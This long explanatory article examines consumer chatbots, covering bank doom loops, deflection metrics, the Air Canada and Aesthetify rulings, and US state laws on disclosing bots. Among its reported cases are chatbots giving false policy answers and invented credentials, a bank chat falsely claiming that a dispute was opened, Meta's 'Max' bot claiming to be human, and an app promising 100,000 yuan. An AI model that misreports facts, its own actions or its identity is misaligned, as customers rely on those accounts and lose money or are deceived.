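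OpenAI's advertising revenue is still small. In August 2026 it reached an annual rate of $1 billion, less than a dollar a year per weekly user. The target of $100 billion would be about $83 for each of today's 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly as much as the $96 that an American pays for a year of ChatGPT Go. More users would reduce the amount needed per user, but OpenAI would probably also have to show more ads or charge more for them. Advertisers may well pay more for a place inside the answer than underneath it.

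For now, people on the Free plan can refuse ads in exchange for fewer messages. This is a fair trade for someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe twice a week, but a much harder one for someone who talks to it every night.

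## Bank chatbots and customers who cannot reach a person

A customer with money missing from a bank account has fewer options than someone who dislikes the ads in ChatGPT and can switch to another assistant. Only the bank can look into the payment and put the money back. The customer may know exactly what went wrong and have a receipt to prove it, but that does little good if the bank answers through a chatbot that can't act on it.

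### The bureau's study of 2023

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces consumer law against banks and other lenders and collects complaints about them from the public. Its June 2023 report, *Chatbots in consumer finance*, drew on these complaints, a market review and figures from trade publications. The report found that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and estimated that about 37% of the population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The estimate is based on a figure of 98 million people from the research firm Insider Intelligence. That is closer to 30% of all Americans, so the 37% probably refers to adults.

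Chatbots appeal to banks because they answer at any hour and cost less than staff. Bank of America's chatbot, Erica, had served nearly 32 million customers in more than a billion interactions by October 2022. The bureau cites savings of $8 billion a year, or about 70 cents per interaction, but these figures are predictions from a 2017 Juniper Research forecast.

The bureau concluded that chatbots may be useful for basic questions but become less so as problems get more complicated. Several customers had complained of doom loops, in which automated exchanges keep returning them to the same unhelpful answers or menus. In June 2020 someone received a debt collection notice for money they said they did not owe. The collector's chat kept telling them to log in, but they had no account. In July 2022 a credit card customer who tried to pay a bill on the day it was due said the virtual assistant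 "kept sending me in circles", and expected a late fee. If the card company charged one, it would have earned money from its chatbot's failure, whether or not it meant to.

The study has weaker evidence on wrong answers. It warns that language models have trouble distinguishing correct from incorrect information, but the tests it cites were of general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, not banks' own bots. It also suggests that automated systems may be less likely than people to waive a fee or negotiate a price. That is plausible, but the supporting reference is an article about rent-setting software.

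Complaints are good evidence that a problem exists, but not of how common it is. Erie Meyer, then the bureau's chief technologist, said in Marketplace's *For banking customers AI chatbots may have trust issues* (2023) that the complaint database did not show people who could get a straight answer. But such people have little reason to complain. The study also cites a survey in which 78% of people who had used a chatbot needed a human afterwards because the bot had failed them. Inman's *Regulators are tracking complaints about deficient financial chatbots* (2023) traces that figure to UJET, which sells software for contact centres.

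Banks responded with an American Bankers Association survey in which 95% of account holders rated their bank's customer service as good or better, according to Fox Business' *Banking industry pushes back on CFPB's warning over use of AI chatbots*. The question was about service in general, and most people probably have no dispute with their bank in a given year. A bank could therefore satisfy 95% of its customers even if most of those with a serious problem could not get past its chatbot.

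### What became of the bureau's work

The study created no new obligations. In its press release, the CFPB advised banks not to make a chatbot their main service channel when it clearly could not meet customers' needs. A CFPB blog post explained how existing law might apply. A bank could break the law, for example, by giving customers inaccurate information or by failing to fix problems that kept them from their money. The post is now marked as archived and warns that it may be outdated.

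The technology vendor Seiright writes that the bureau's headcount has fallen towards a third of what it was and that the bureau has stopped most of the examinations that would have tested banks' compliance. The underlying laws still apply, as Seiright points out, but a customer whose bank ignores them now has less chance of help from a federal examiner. Hicks (2026), writing for the advocacy group Protect Borrowers, reports that the bureau has also said it is giving student loans lower priority in enforcement and supervision.

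Chen (2026) reports in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* that complaints to the regulator had increased fivefold by September 2026, and attributes the rise to ordinary people using AI to file them. With a third of the staff, this would mean about fifteen times as many complaints per employee, though the two figures may not cover the same period. Customers have gained an easier way to complain just as the regulator has become less able to respond. The rise also makes complaint totals a worse guide to how banks are behaving, because some of it reflects easier filing.

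The bureau overhauled its complaint portal in early 2026. Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) objected that the change would deter people with real grievances. One of them, April Kuehnhoff, said the bureau was "aggressively discouraging actual complaints" (NCLC, 2026).

### One disputed charge

Suppose a customer finds a $180 card payment to a shop they have never heard of. They open the bank's app and type, "I don't recognise this payment." A rule-based bot, the kind much of the industry was using in 2023, looks for particular words. If the bank has set it to start a dispute only when a message contains the word "dispute", this message won't start one, and the bot may respond to "payment" by explaining how to pay a bill. The CFPB also describes bots that repeat the data a customer is challenging, which here might mean confirming that the $180 left the account on Tuesday.

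People with limited English are less likely to use the word the chatbot recognizes. A current language model would understand the message in almost any phrasing, but the bank still has to give the model a tool for opening disputes and decide whether it may return the $180 while staff investigate.

A bot or a clerk may also say that a dispute is open when it isn't. In a complaint from January 2023, a customer reported that an agent on a bank's chat service had promised that a dispute would be opened and a conditional credit would arrive within 48 hours. Neither happened. A second agent confirmed that the first had opened nothing, repeated the promise and could not give a case number. Another 48 hours later, the customer was talking to a third. The complaint uses the word "agents", so some or all of them may have been people working from a script. Either way, the customer could not reach anyone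 with both the authority and the means to open the case.

Banks have good reasons to limit what a chatbot can do with money. If typing a certain sentence were enough to get a $180 refund, fraudsters would soon learn to type it. The bureau itself warns that scammers can program bots to extract information from other bots. A cautious bank might therefore let its chatbot open a dispute but leave the refund to an employee.

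The customer then needs to be transferred to a person, and the bank decides when to offer a transfer and how many people to employ to take them. Consumer Reports (2026) notes that AI in financial services can also route customer service contacts, and that consumers usually can't tell when a firm is using it. Someone who has waited an hour may not know whether everyone is waiting that long or whether software has put them in a slower queue.

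A chatbot may offer to connect a customer to a person and then fail to do it. After hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account in the summer of 2026, the company's assistant said it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a human. She typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer. According to *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (2026), this happened four times. The assistant had introduced itself as generative AI that was still in testing, so these "doom loops" are not limited to older keyword bots. PayPal may have failed to connect the offer to a working transfer, but a customer can't tell whether the transfer is broken or the company is refusing it.

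Weeks later, the customer with the $180 charge may need to prove that they reported it on the first day. The bank has the full transcript, but the customer has only what they saved. One person, for example, sent the bureau screenshots of a chatbot stuck on its typing screen.

Delay burdens the customer far more than the bank. Suppose the customer needs four chats of 25 minutes each, and only the fourth reaches an employee who opens the dispute. If the bank saves 70 cents per chat, it has saved $2.10 on the first three. The customer has spent 100 minutes and has been $180 short for however many days this took, which could mean a late rent payment. If the disputed charge is one of the bank's own fees, the bank also keeps the money in the meantime. Robert Kaplan, a health researcher at Stanford, calls such delays a "hidden tax" on customers' time and effort.

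The bank risks breaking the law if it ignores a valid dispute. A firm can also be liable for what its chatbot says, as Air Canada was after its chatbot wrongly promised a refund. The bank also risks losing the customer, but the customer can't take this dispute to another bank, and closing the account while $180 is missing could make matters worse.

Competition corrects this less than one might expect. The CFPB points out that customers discover how good a bank's service is only after they have joined and something has gone wrong. This resembles Akerlof's used-car market, because a bank with plenty of well-trained staff has trouble proving this to customers before they join and may lose them to a bank that spends the money on a better interest rate. Borrowers also have little or no say in which company services their mortgage or keeps their credit record.

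### What a deflection rate counts

Firms often judge a service chatbot by its deflection rate, the share of contacts that never reach staff. The rate is easy to calculate and closely tied to wage costs. A high rate can also reflect good service. A customer who gets their balance in five seconds does not need an employee, and the queue is shorter for people who do.

This measure also counts customers who give up as successes, because they never reach staff either. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, uses the industry's other name for it, "containment", and describes a customer who gets a response, closes the chat and appears on the firm's dashboard as a success. Brinsa also recounts a public comment from a New Yorker who spent more than four minutes shouting at a pharmacy's AI phone system just to leave a message. If a caller like this abandons the prescription, the pharmacy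 can count the call as contained.

A hypothetical bank receives 1,000 customer contacts, and its chatbot solves 600 of them. The bank then makes the option to reach a person harder to find and changes nothing else.

| | Handoff easy to find | Handoff hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Bot solves the problem | 600 | 600 |
| Customer gives up | 150 | 275 |
| Customer reaches staff | 250 | 125 |
| Deflection rate | 75% | 87.5% |

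The deflection rate has risen by 12.5 points, even though the bot is no better than before and 125 more people have given up. A manager who sees only that rate would conclude the change had worked. This can happen without anyone at the bank wanting people to give up, as long as staff keep whichever version of the chat window has the higher deflection rate.

Repeated attempts distort the deflection rate further. The customer with the $180 charge contacted the bank four times and reached staff once. A bank that counts each chat separately would record a 75% deflection rate for this customer, even though the bot never solved the problem.

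A bank could judge its chatbot better by using data it already has to check whether people who complained about a payment ended up with an open dispute, came back within a week, or phoned a branch instead. Customers and outside researchers can't see this data, so they can't tell whether an advertised rate of 80% means that the bot is excellent or that customers struggle to reach a person. The bank thus has an information advantage about its service as well as its products.

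### The research New York cited

On 20 October 2026, New York City's consumer agency proposed a rule against doom loops that would also require firms to give customers a way to reach a person. According to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026), the city cited new research by the group and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy. The agency's commissioner, Samuel Levine, said companies "hid behind technology" to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds (Sundaram, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, 2026).

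The city's citation is not independent confirmation of the research, because the regulator and the centre share a network and an outlook. Protect Borrowers campaigns for people in debt. Meyer, who spoke for the federal bureau about doom loops in 2023, and Stephanie Nguyen are now senior fellows at the Columbia centre, according to the biographies in a workplace-monitoring project by Nguyen, Kaplan and colleagues. In late 2025 Levine, Meyer and Nguyen wrote a guide with EPIC on how existing law applies to chatbots for children. These ties don't make them wrong, and people who have enforced consumer law for years are well placed to recognise a bad practice, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organisations would be.

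Like the bureau's complaints, other recent accounts don't measure how often chatbots fail. Resolver's *Artificial Incompetence* (2026) reports many stories from British consumers about endless loops and automated menus at banks and other firms, but Resolver had asked for such stories.

### Whether automated service is better

Supporters of automation have a strong case on speed. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), it is fairly common for AI to handle routine service faster and more cheaply than a call centre. In the 2025 study of 400 service episodes, chatbots were quicker to reach but resolved fewer requests. The shopping assistant Javo did as well as human staff, but its customers mostly wanted help buying something. A dispute is a harder test because the customer wants the firm to give money back.

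AI Directory's *Study finds AI debt collection callers persuade less than humans* summarises a working paper that compared AI and human callers on delinquent consumer loans. The AI understood speech, gave information and answered questions, and its calls were about 31 seconds shorter on average. But it was much less effective at getting people to pay, and it may also have harmed their repayment over the longer term. The study measured success for the lender, and a borrower may prefer a less persuasive caller. The results suggest that a bot can handle the information in a call well and still do worse than a person when the customer has to make a costly decision.

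Customers seem to object mainly to bots that don't work. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* that more than half of 1,001 American adults polled admitted trying to get round a chatbot. About 26% said their biggest annoyance was a bot that doesn't understand them, but nearly 23% named long hold times, which automation could shorten. About 85% said they would be likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa, which commissioned the poll, sells AI service agents and has a commercial interest in persuading firms to buy better ones. Even a bot with that success rate would leave one in ten customers needing a person, and they would probably include many of the people with the most at stake.

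According to a market summary by AllMind, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, cut its customer service headcount by about 40%, partly because of AI, and later rehired some staff after problems with quality. This partial rehiring is consistent with a bot that handled routine questions but struggled with the rest, so it doesn't show that the automation failed as a whole.

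Klarna also had a commercial reason to correct its mistake. After a bad experience, a shopper can choose another way to pay at the next checkout, and a shop can offer a rival service. A company that services mortgages faces much less of this pressure because its customers can't easily leave. It could have the same quality problems for years without losing enough business to make rehiring worthwhile.

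Some lenders now use AI for decisions that once required a call to an employee. PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026) describes systems that let borrowers who have fallen behind ask for more time or smaller payments. If a borrower still can't afford the terms offered, staff review the case. This could help people who are embarrassed to discuss a debt or can't phone during working hours. But the lender still sets the range of terms the AI may offer, and a borrower who accepts the first plan may never learn that an employee could have approved a lower payment.

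## Air Canada's chatbot and the refund it wrongly promised

Chatbots sometimes give customers quick, clear answers that are wrong. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced bereavement fares to people who travel because a close relative has died. When Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about these fares, it replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could claim the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue.

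Air Canada's policy differed from the bot's answer. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the same website, where the airline stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the journey. Relying on the bot, Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, one back for $845.38 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) reports that Moffatt had also phoned the airline and was told that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that anyone on the phone mentioned when to apply.

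Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and was still emailing the airline in February, this time with a screenshot of the bot's reply. A representative admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the bot. The airline still refused the refund but offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt says they did not accept. The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

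### Negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt had no lawyer and named no legal ground for the claim. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which means causing someone a loss by carelessly telling them something untrue. The claimant has to prove five elements, showing that each is more likely true than not.

Moffatt first had to show that the airline owed a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because it was selling a service to a consumer and so had to take reasonable care to give customers accurate information. Moffatt also had to show that the statement was untrue or misleading, which Air Canada could hardly deny after its representative's email.

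Negligence was harder to establish, because a careful firm can still make a mistake. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. The airline argued that the correct information was on another page of its website, but it did not explain why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman thought this finding needed more support. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), his commentary on the case, he suggests that the airline could have described how it trained and tested the bot, then argued that the answer was inaccurate but not negligent. The criticism is fair, because a wrong answer doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But only Air Canada knew how it had tested the bot, and it didn't tell the tribunal. If customers had to prove what went wrong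 inside a firm's software, they would almost always lose.

The customer must also have relied on the statement reasonably. The airline's best argument was that Moffatt could have found the right rule by clicking the link. Rivers still found the reliance reasonable, because Moffatt had no reason to know that one section of the website was accurate and another was not. People usually follow a link like this for more detail, and seldom to check the answer they have just read.

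Finally, Moffatt had to show that the false statement caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, and set the loss at the difference between the fare Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. This amount was close to the refund the chatbot had promised, although the tribunal did not treat the promise as a contract.

### Whether the chatbot was somebody else

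Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. Press accounts often attribute the idea of a separate entity to the airline, but the phrase comes from Rivers. The airline's argument was broader, and would also have freed it from responsibility for what a clerk at the ticket desk told customers.

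Rivers answered that a chatbot is still part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from a static page or a bot. If Rivers had decided the opposite, Moffatt would have had nobody to claim from, because a chatbot has no money and cannot be a party to a case.

Courts had reached similar conclusions about much older machines. Sookman cites a 1972 American case in which an insurer had to honour a policy renewal that its computer had issued by mistake. The Air Canada bot may have had more in common with that computer than with ChatGPT. In *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an airline spokesperson told the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine that the company had developed the bot before generative AI became available. So the error was probably in an answer that somebody had written or approved, rather than one a language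 model had made up.

### The award and the evidence

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Moffatt had asked for $880, but that figure left out the taxes and charges that also apply to bereavement fares. The damages should apparently have been $20 higher, because Rivers understated the total price of the two tickets by $10, giving $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and overstated the reduced price of the outbound flight by another $10.

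The case is a simple example of information asymmetry. Air Canada had published two conflicting rules and knew which one it would apply. Moffatt could have found both but could not tell which was right without asking an employee that exact question. The airline also knew the true bereavement fare, the terms of its contract and how the chatbot worked.

Air Canada did not share much of this with the tribunal, and that counted against it. The airline relied on terms in its tariff (its conditions of carriage) but did not produce them, so Rivers rejected that defence. It also offered no evidence of the bereavement fare. Rivers drew an adverse inference, assuming that the airline had withheld this evidence because it would not help its case, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380.

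Customers still have to prove what the bot told them. Moffatt proved it with a screenshot, without which the airline could have denied that the bot had ever mentioned 90 days. Moffatt might have won anyway, since Rivers accepted Moffatt's word about the phone call. But a customer with no copy of a chat depends on the firm to search its own logs, or on a tribunal that will hold the firm's silence against it.

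A customer may not be able to prove what a chatbot said by asking it again. A language model can answer the same question differently the next day, and a firm that receives a complaint has good reason to correct its bot immediately. The correction protects later customers, but it also removes the first customer's easiest way to show that the problem existed.

### How little one win changes

The tribunal can resolve most small claims up to $5,000, according to British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act*. Its decisions set no binding precedent, even for its own members, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Searching CRT Decisions*. A judge can exempt a dispute from the tribunal process if it raises an issue important enough to need a precedent, according to the Provincial Court of British Columbia. No judge exempted this dispute, so another customer with the same screenshot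 would have to argue the case from the beginning.

Few people would bother to bring a claim like Moffatt's. Moffatt waited 15 months from the first ticket to the decision and won less than the price of the return flight. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 1,000 travellers, each of whom loses $650. If ten of them claim and win what Moffatt won, the airline pays about $8,100 for an error that cost its customers $650,000. The airline therefore has less reason to look for errors of this kind than for errors that cost it money.

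### A German court and two beauty doctors

A German case avoided this problem because a consumer organisation brought it. Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments, and its managing directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were and offered to book an appointment, although neither doctor had completed any specialist training. When asked again in different words, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany.

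Aesthetify argued before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm that its bot worked autonomously, so the bot's answers did not result from any human decision. It added that an outside contractor had built the bot and trained it only on texts from the website, none of which contained the error. In its judgment of 12 May 2026, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court replied that Aesthetify had decided to use the bot and could control it. After the organisation's warning letter, the company had instructed the bot to give neutral answers about specialist titles and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist", and the false answers stopped.

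The court therefore treated the bot's answers as the company's own conduct. It compared the bot to a program that assembles contracts from a user's entries, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already attributed to the firm behind it. The judges also thought a careful firm would have tested this question before launch, because people considering cosmetic surgery would obviously ask it.

The court prohibited the claims under German unfair competition law, which follows the EU test for misleading practices, and threatened fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. The ban protects every visitor to the website, including those who never took a screenshot. But nobody who had booked an appointment because of a false title got any money from the ruling. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify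 GmbH* (2026) listed the case as not final in June.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may point to a trend toward making companies "effectively" strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable even when they took care. That describes the German prohibition better than the Canadian award, because Moffatt had to show negligence to get damages, though Rivers did not require much proof of it.

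### Regulators and legislators

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes much the same position. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied it. They must answer questions about prices, products and rights accurately, check the bot's conversations regularly and correct problems quickly. A firm that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, though RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding.

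California law now bars the argument that Aesthetify tried. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI cannot claim in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* records support from the state's federation of unions and opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American decision comparable to the Canadian and German ones.

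A regulator's support doesn't always lead to a refund. The head of Utah's consumer protection division said that "the chatbot did it" was no excuse for breaking a promise to a customer. But KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* reports that the division did not investigate the case that prompted the comment, in which Robert Brown had relied on a home warranty company's chatbot.

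### Promises that no firm would make

Firms can reasonably object to being bound by everything a chatbot writes, because customers can talk a language model into absurd offers. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, describes a shop whose chatbot was not authorised to give discounts but eventually produced a code for 80% off. The customer paid a deposit on a large order and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit.

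Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, so that a firm answers for its bot as it would for its staff. Even then, the shop might not have to honour the code. Under the usual rule of apparent authority, an agent's promise binds a firm if the firm's own conduct gave the customer good reason to think the agent had authority to make it. An airline might have a 90-day window for refunds, but a customer who has bargained a bot up to 80% has reason to suspect a malfunction. The Hamm court left open the similar question of whether a firm is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions.

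A Chinese court did more to protect the company behind an AI. In June 2025 a user of a general AI app asked about university admissions and received the address of a nonexistent campus. When he objected, the app promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI has no civil status and cannot make binding declarations, and that the developer had not authorised the app to speak for the company.

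The outcome seems right, since nobody could seriously expect 100,000 yuan from an app over a wrong address. The reasoning would be more troubling if courts applied it to a shop's own bot, because a shop puts its bot on its website to speak for it. Unlike the app's developer, who wasn't selling university places, Air Canada was selling the flight its bot described.

### Disclaimers

Many firms display a warning under the chat window that AI can make mistakes. Air Canada does not appear to have relied on such a warning, as Sookman observed, so the tribunal never had to consider one. A disclaimer could matter most in deciding whether a customer reasonably relied on the chatbot. In the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, Sookman asked whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI's advice when "you know they can be unreliable".

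The German courts have been unsympathetic to this argument. Aesthetify claimed that consumers check a chatbot's answers, knowing that it makes errors. The Hamm judges found no evidence of this, and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more because machines seem less prone to error. They added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it had expected customers to distrust it. The judges' view of consumer trust was their own assessment, and it seems to conflict with the 2019 loan experiment, in which people thought a bot less knowledgeable once they knew it was a bot. But both can be true, since someone can dislike a bot's sales pitch and still believe what it says about a doctor's qualifications.

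In June 2026 a Munich court rejected a similar defence from Google, whose AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that Google argued users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The ruling gives only limited guidance on customers who have agreed to terms or read a warning, because the publishers harmed in this case had done neither.

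In China, by contrast, warnings help the provider. Liang writes in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that Chinese courts judge AI companies by their conduct, and that companies with conspicuous, repeated warnings and reasonable technical safeguards have so far defeated such claims.

A warning is most defensible when it tells customers what to do, such as "Check the fare rules here before you book". A general notice that any answer may be wrong leaves them to check everything, which removes most of the benefit of asking a bot. It would also let the firm keep the sales that confident answers bring in while customers pay for the errors. But a firm that fears liability can make its bot say too little. Aesthetify's filter stopped the false claims about Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick by suppressing the word "specialist", so a visitor who asks which of the clinic's other doctors are specialists may no longer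 get a useful answer.

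## American state laws requiring bots to identify themselves

The rulings against Air Canada and Aesthetify concerned false answers. Several American states have passed laws on a narrower question, whether a firm must tell customers that they are talking to a bot. California passed its law, SB 1001, in September 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release. The law took effect on 1 July 2019.

### California's test of intent

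The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". That definition fits a fake social network profile better than a chat window on a shop's website. "Online" means on a public website or app, so the law would probably not have covered the voice bot that sold loans by telephone in the 2019 experiment.

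Under this law, using a bot account is illegal only if the firm intends to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity, and does so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. A firm that clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

Suppose a shop's chat window opens with "Hi, I'm Emma!" and a photo of a smiling woman. Emma is a language model, but the shop hopes customers will think it is a member of staff, because they buy more when they do. A customer asks about a mattress, gets the right price, size and delivery date, and buys it. The shop intended to mislead the customer about what Emma was, but not about the content of its messages, since everything Emma wrote about the mattress was true. The shop therefore probably complied with the law, even though it didn't disclose that Emma was a bot.

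A prosecutor could argue that "I'm Emma" is itself part of the content. But if a court agreed, the second intention would add almost nothing to the first, and courts are usually reluctant to interpret a law in a way that makes one of its requirements redundant. The case would be clearer if Emma invented a sale that ended at midnight, but California already prohibits false advertising, so the shop would be breaking the law even if Emma were a person. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) adds that the intentions SB 1001 requires may often be hard to prove.

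SB 1001 sets no penalty and does not say who should enforce it. Anyone bringing a case would have to rely on another statute, such as California's general ban on unlawful business practices. There appear to be no reported enforcement actions in the seven years since the law took effect. This may be because most firms disclose their bots anyway, or because nobody has thought a case worth bringing. At least one law firm sees potential in such claims. The Lyon Firm's *Undisclosed AI Chatbot Lawsuits* (April 2026) advertised the subject to consumers.

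### AB 410

In 2025 Lori Wilson, a member of the California Assembly, proposed removing both intentions from the law. Her bill, AB 410, would have required firms to ensure that their bots disclosed that they were bots when they first communicated with someone, answered truthfully if asked, and did not try to mislead anyone about their identity. These duties would have applied to any bot, whatever its purpose, that ran on generative AI without human oversight and that a reasonable person could believe was human. The bill also replaced "account" with "account or application", which would have removed any doubt about Emma's chat window. The state's attorney general and local prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

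The second duty dealt with chatbots that carry a label but still claim to be real when asked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) quotes Wired's tests of Meta's celebrity chatbots, which had the notice "AI by Meta" under their names. When the magazine asked a chef character called Max whether it was an AI, Max replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" An answer like that may make a customer doubt the label.

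Microsoft supported the bill. Civil liberties groups objected, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) sets out their arguments. Oakland Privacy argued that some bots serve the public and that anonymity protects whistleblowers. One of its members had built a bot that posted a notice whenever a local council was due to discuss surveillance equipment. The group wanted the law to stay focused on deceptive bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for free expression online, said that a rule for every bot would violate the First Amendment. It argued that a program that answers common questions with prepared text is only passing on what its developers wrote.

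The committee's staff replied that this fits language models less well, because nobody writes their answers in advance. They added that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules, and that this one did not restrict what bots could discuss. Both arguments seem stronger for a shop than for an activist, because disclosing a bot does not stop a shop from expressing an opinion, and a shop does not need the anonymity that Oakland Privacy wanted to protect.

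The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2 on 3 June 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 13 to 0. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations then held it back on 29 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The committee had warned in *AB 410* (2025) of "potentially significant" costs to the courts, because a new penalty could lead to cases that would not otherwise be filed. SB 1001 avoids that expense because it gives people little reason to sue. The bill had not moved by July 2026, so California still has its 2018 test.

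### Other states' rules for commercial bots

New Jersey, Utah and Maine have passed laws on bots that deal with consumers, and each law applies in different circumstances. Colorado's rule, which takes effect in 2027, covers decisions more than conversations.

| State | When the firm must disclose | What is covered | Penalty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | When it intends to mislead people about both the bot and the content | Online accounts used for sales or elections | None of its own | Nobody named |
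| New Jersey, 2020 | Always, at the outset | Online bots that sell or advertise merchandise or real estate, or campaign in elections | $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 | Civil action; the attorney general can seek injunctions |
| Utah, 2024, amended 2025 | When a customer clearly asks; at the start for some licensed services | Generative AI in consumer transactions | Up to $2,500 per violation | Division of Consumer Protection |
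| Maine, 2025 | When a reasonable consumer may be misled | Chatbots and other computer technology in trade | As for other unfair trade practices | Under the Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| Colorado, from 2027 | When automated technology materially influences an important decision | Decisions on loans, insurance, jobs, housing and similar matters | As for other deceptive trade practices | Attorney general only |

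An earlier draft from the New Jersey Legislature shows that lawmakers removed California's test of intent from the state's bill. The Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019), approved in January 2020, would require Emma, the mattress shop's chatbot, to identify itself before making a sale, whatever the shop intended. The rule is easy to apply, but it covers only sales and advertising. If a customer complained about the mattress a month later, the shop could argue that the conversation had nothing to do with a sale, and a bank could say the same about a disputed payment.

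Utah law would let the chatbot Emma stay silent about being a bot until a customer asked, and customers who suspect nothing won't ask. The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires the question to be "clear and unambiguous". Most replies in *RealityTest* were less direct than that, and a customer who asks whether Emma is married probably hasn't triggered the disclosure requirement.

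Utah requires disclosure at the start only from people in licensed or state-certified occupations, and only for "high-risk" interactions, such as those that collect health data or give financial, legal or medical advice. The mattress shop isn't in one of these occupations, so it doesn't have this duty even if a customer tells Emma about a back operation. The law also doesn't cover bots with scripted answers.

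Utah gives firms an incentive to disclose more. The state cannot penalise a firm under the disclosure rules if its bot clearly discloses what it is at the outset and throughout the conversation. If a firm breaks the rules, a court can order it to pay the money it made from doing so to the people it harmed, which is more useful to them than a fine that goes to the state.

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) requires a firm to disclose its bot if a reasonable consumer could otherwise take it for a human. Emma, with its name and photo, would need a notice, but a bot called MattressBot with a picture of a robot might not. The law covers spoken as well as written conversations, so it could apply to a sales call like those in the loan experiment. DLA Piper notes that nobody has to prove that a customer was misled or harmed.

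Maine's law can come to cover more or fewer chatbots without being amended. As chatbots become more convincing, reasonable people will mistake more of them for humans, and more firms will have to disclose that they are using one. But if customers come to assume that a bot answers every chat, a firm could argue that its unlabelled chatbot doesn't mislead them.

The fines in New Jersey and Utah are large enough to matter if regulators impose them. In the invented example of 10,000 loan calls, the firm gained about 40,000 euros by not disclosing the bot, and about 16 fines of $2,500 would cancel most of that gain. Utah's regulator could look for violations by posing as a customer and asking the bot what it is. In New Jersey and Maine, an investigator who gets a message from "Emma" would first have to show that no employee was typing, and the best evidence of that is in the firm's own records.

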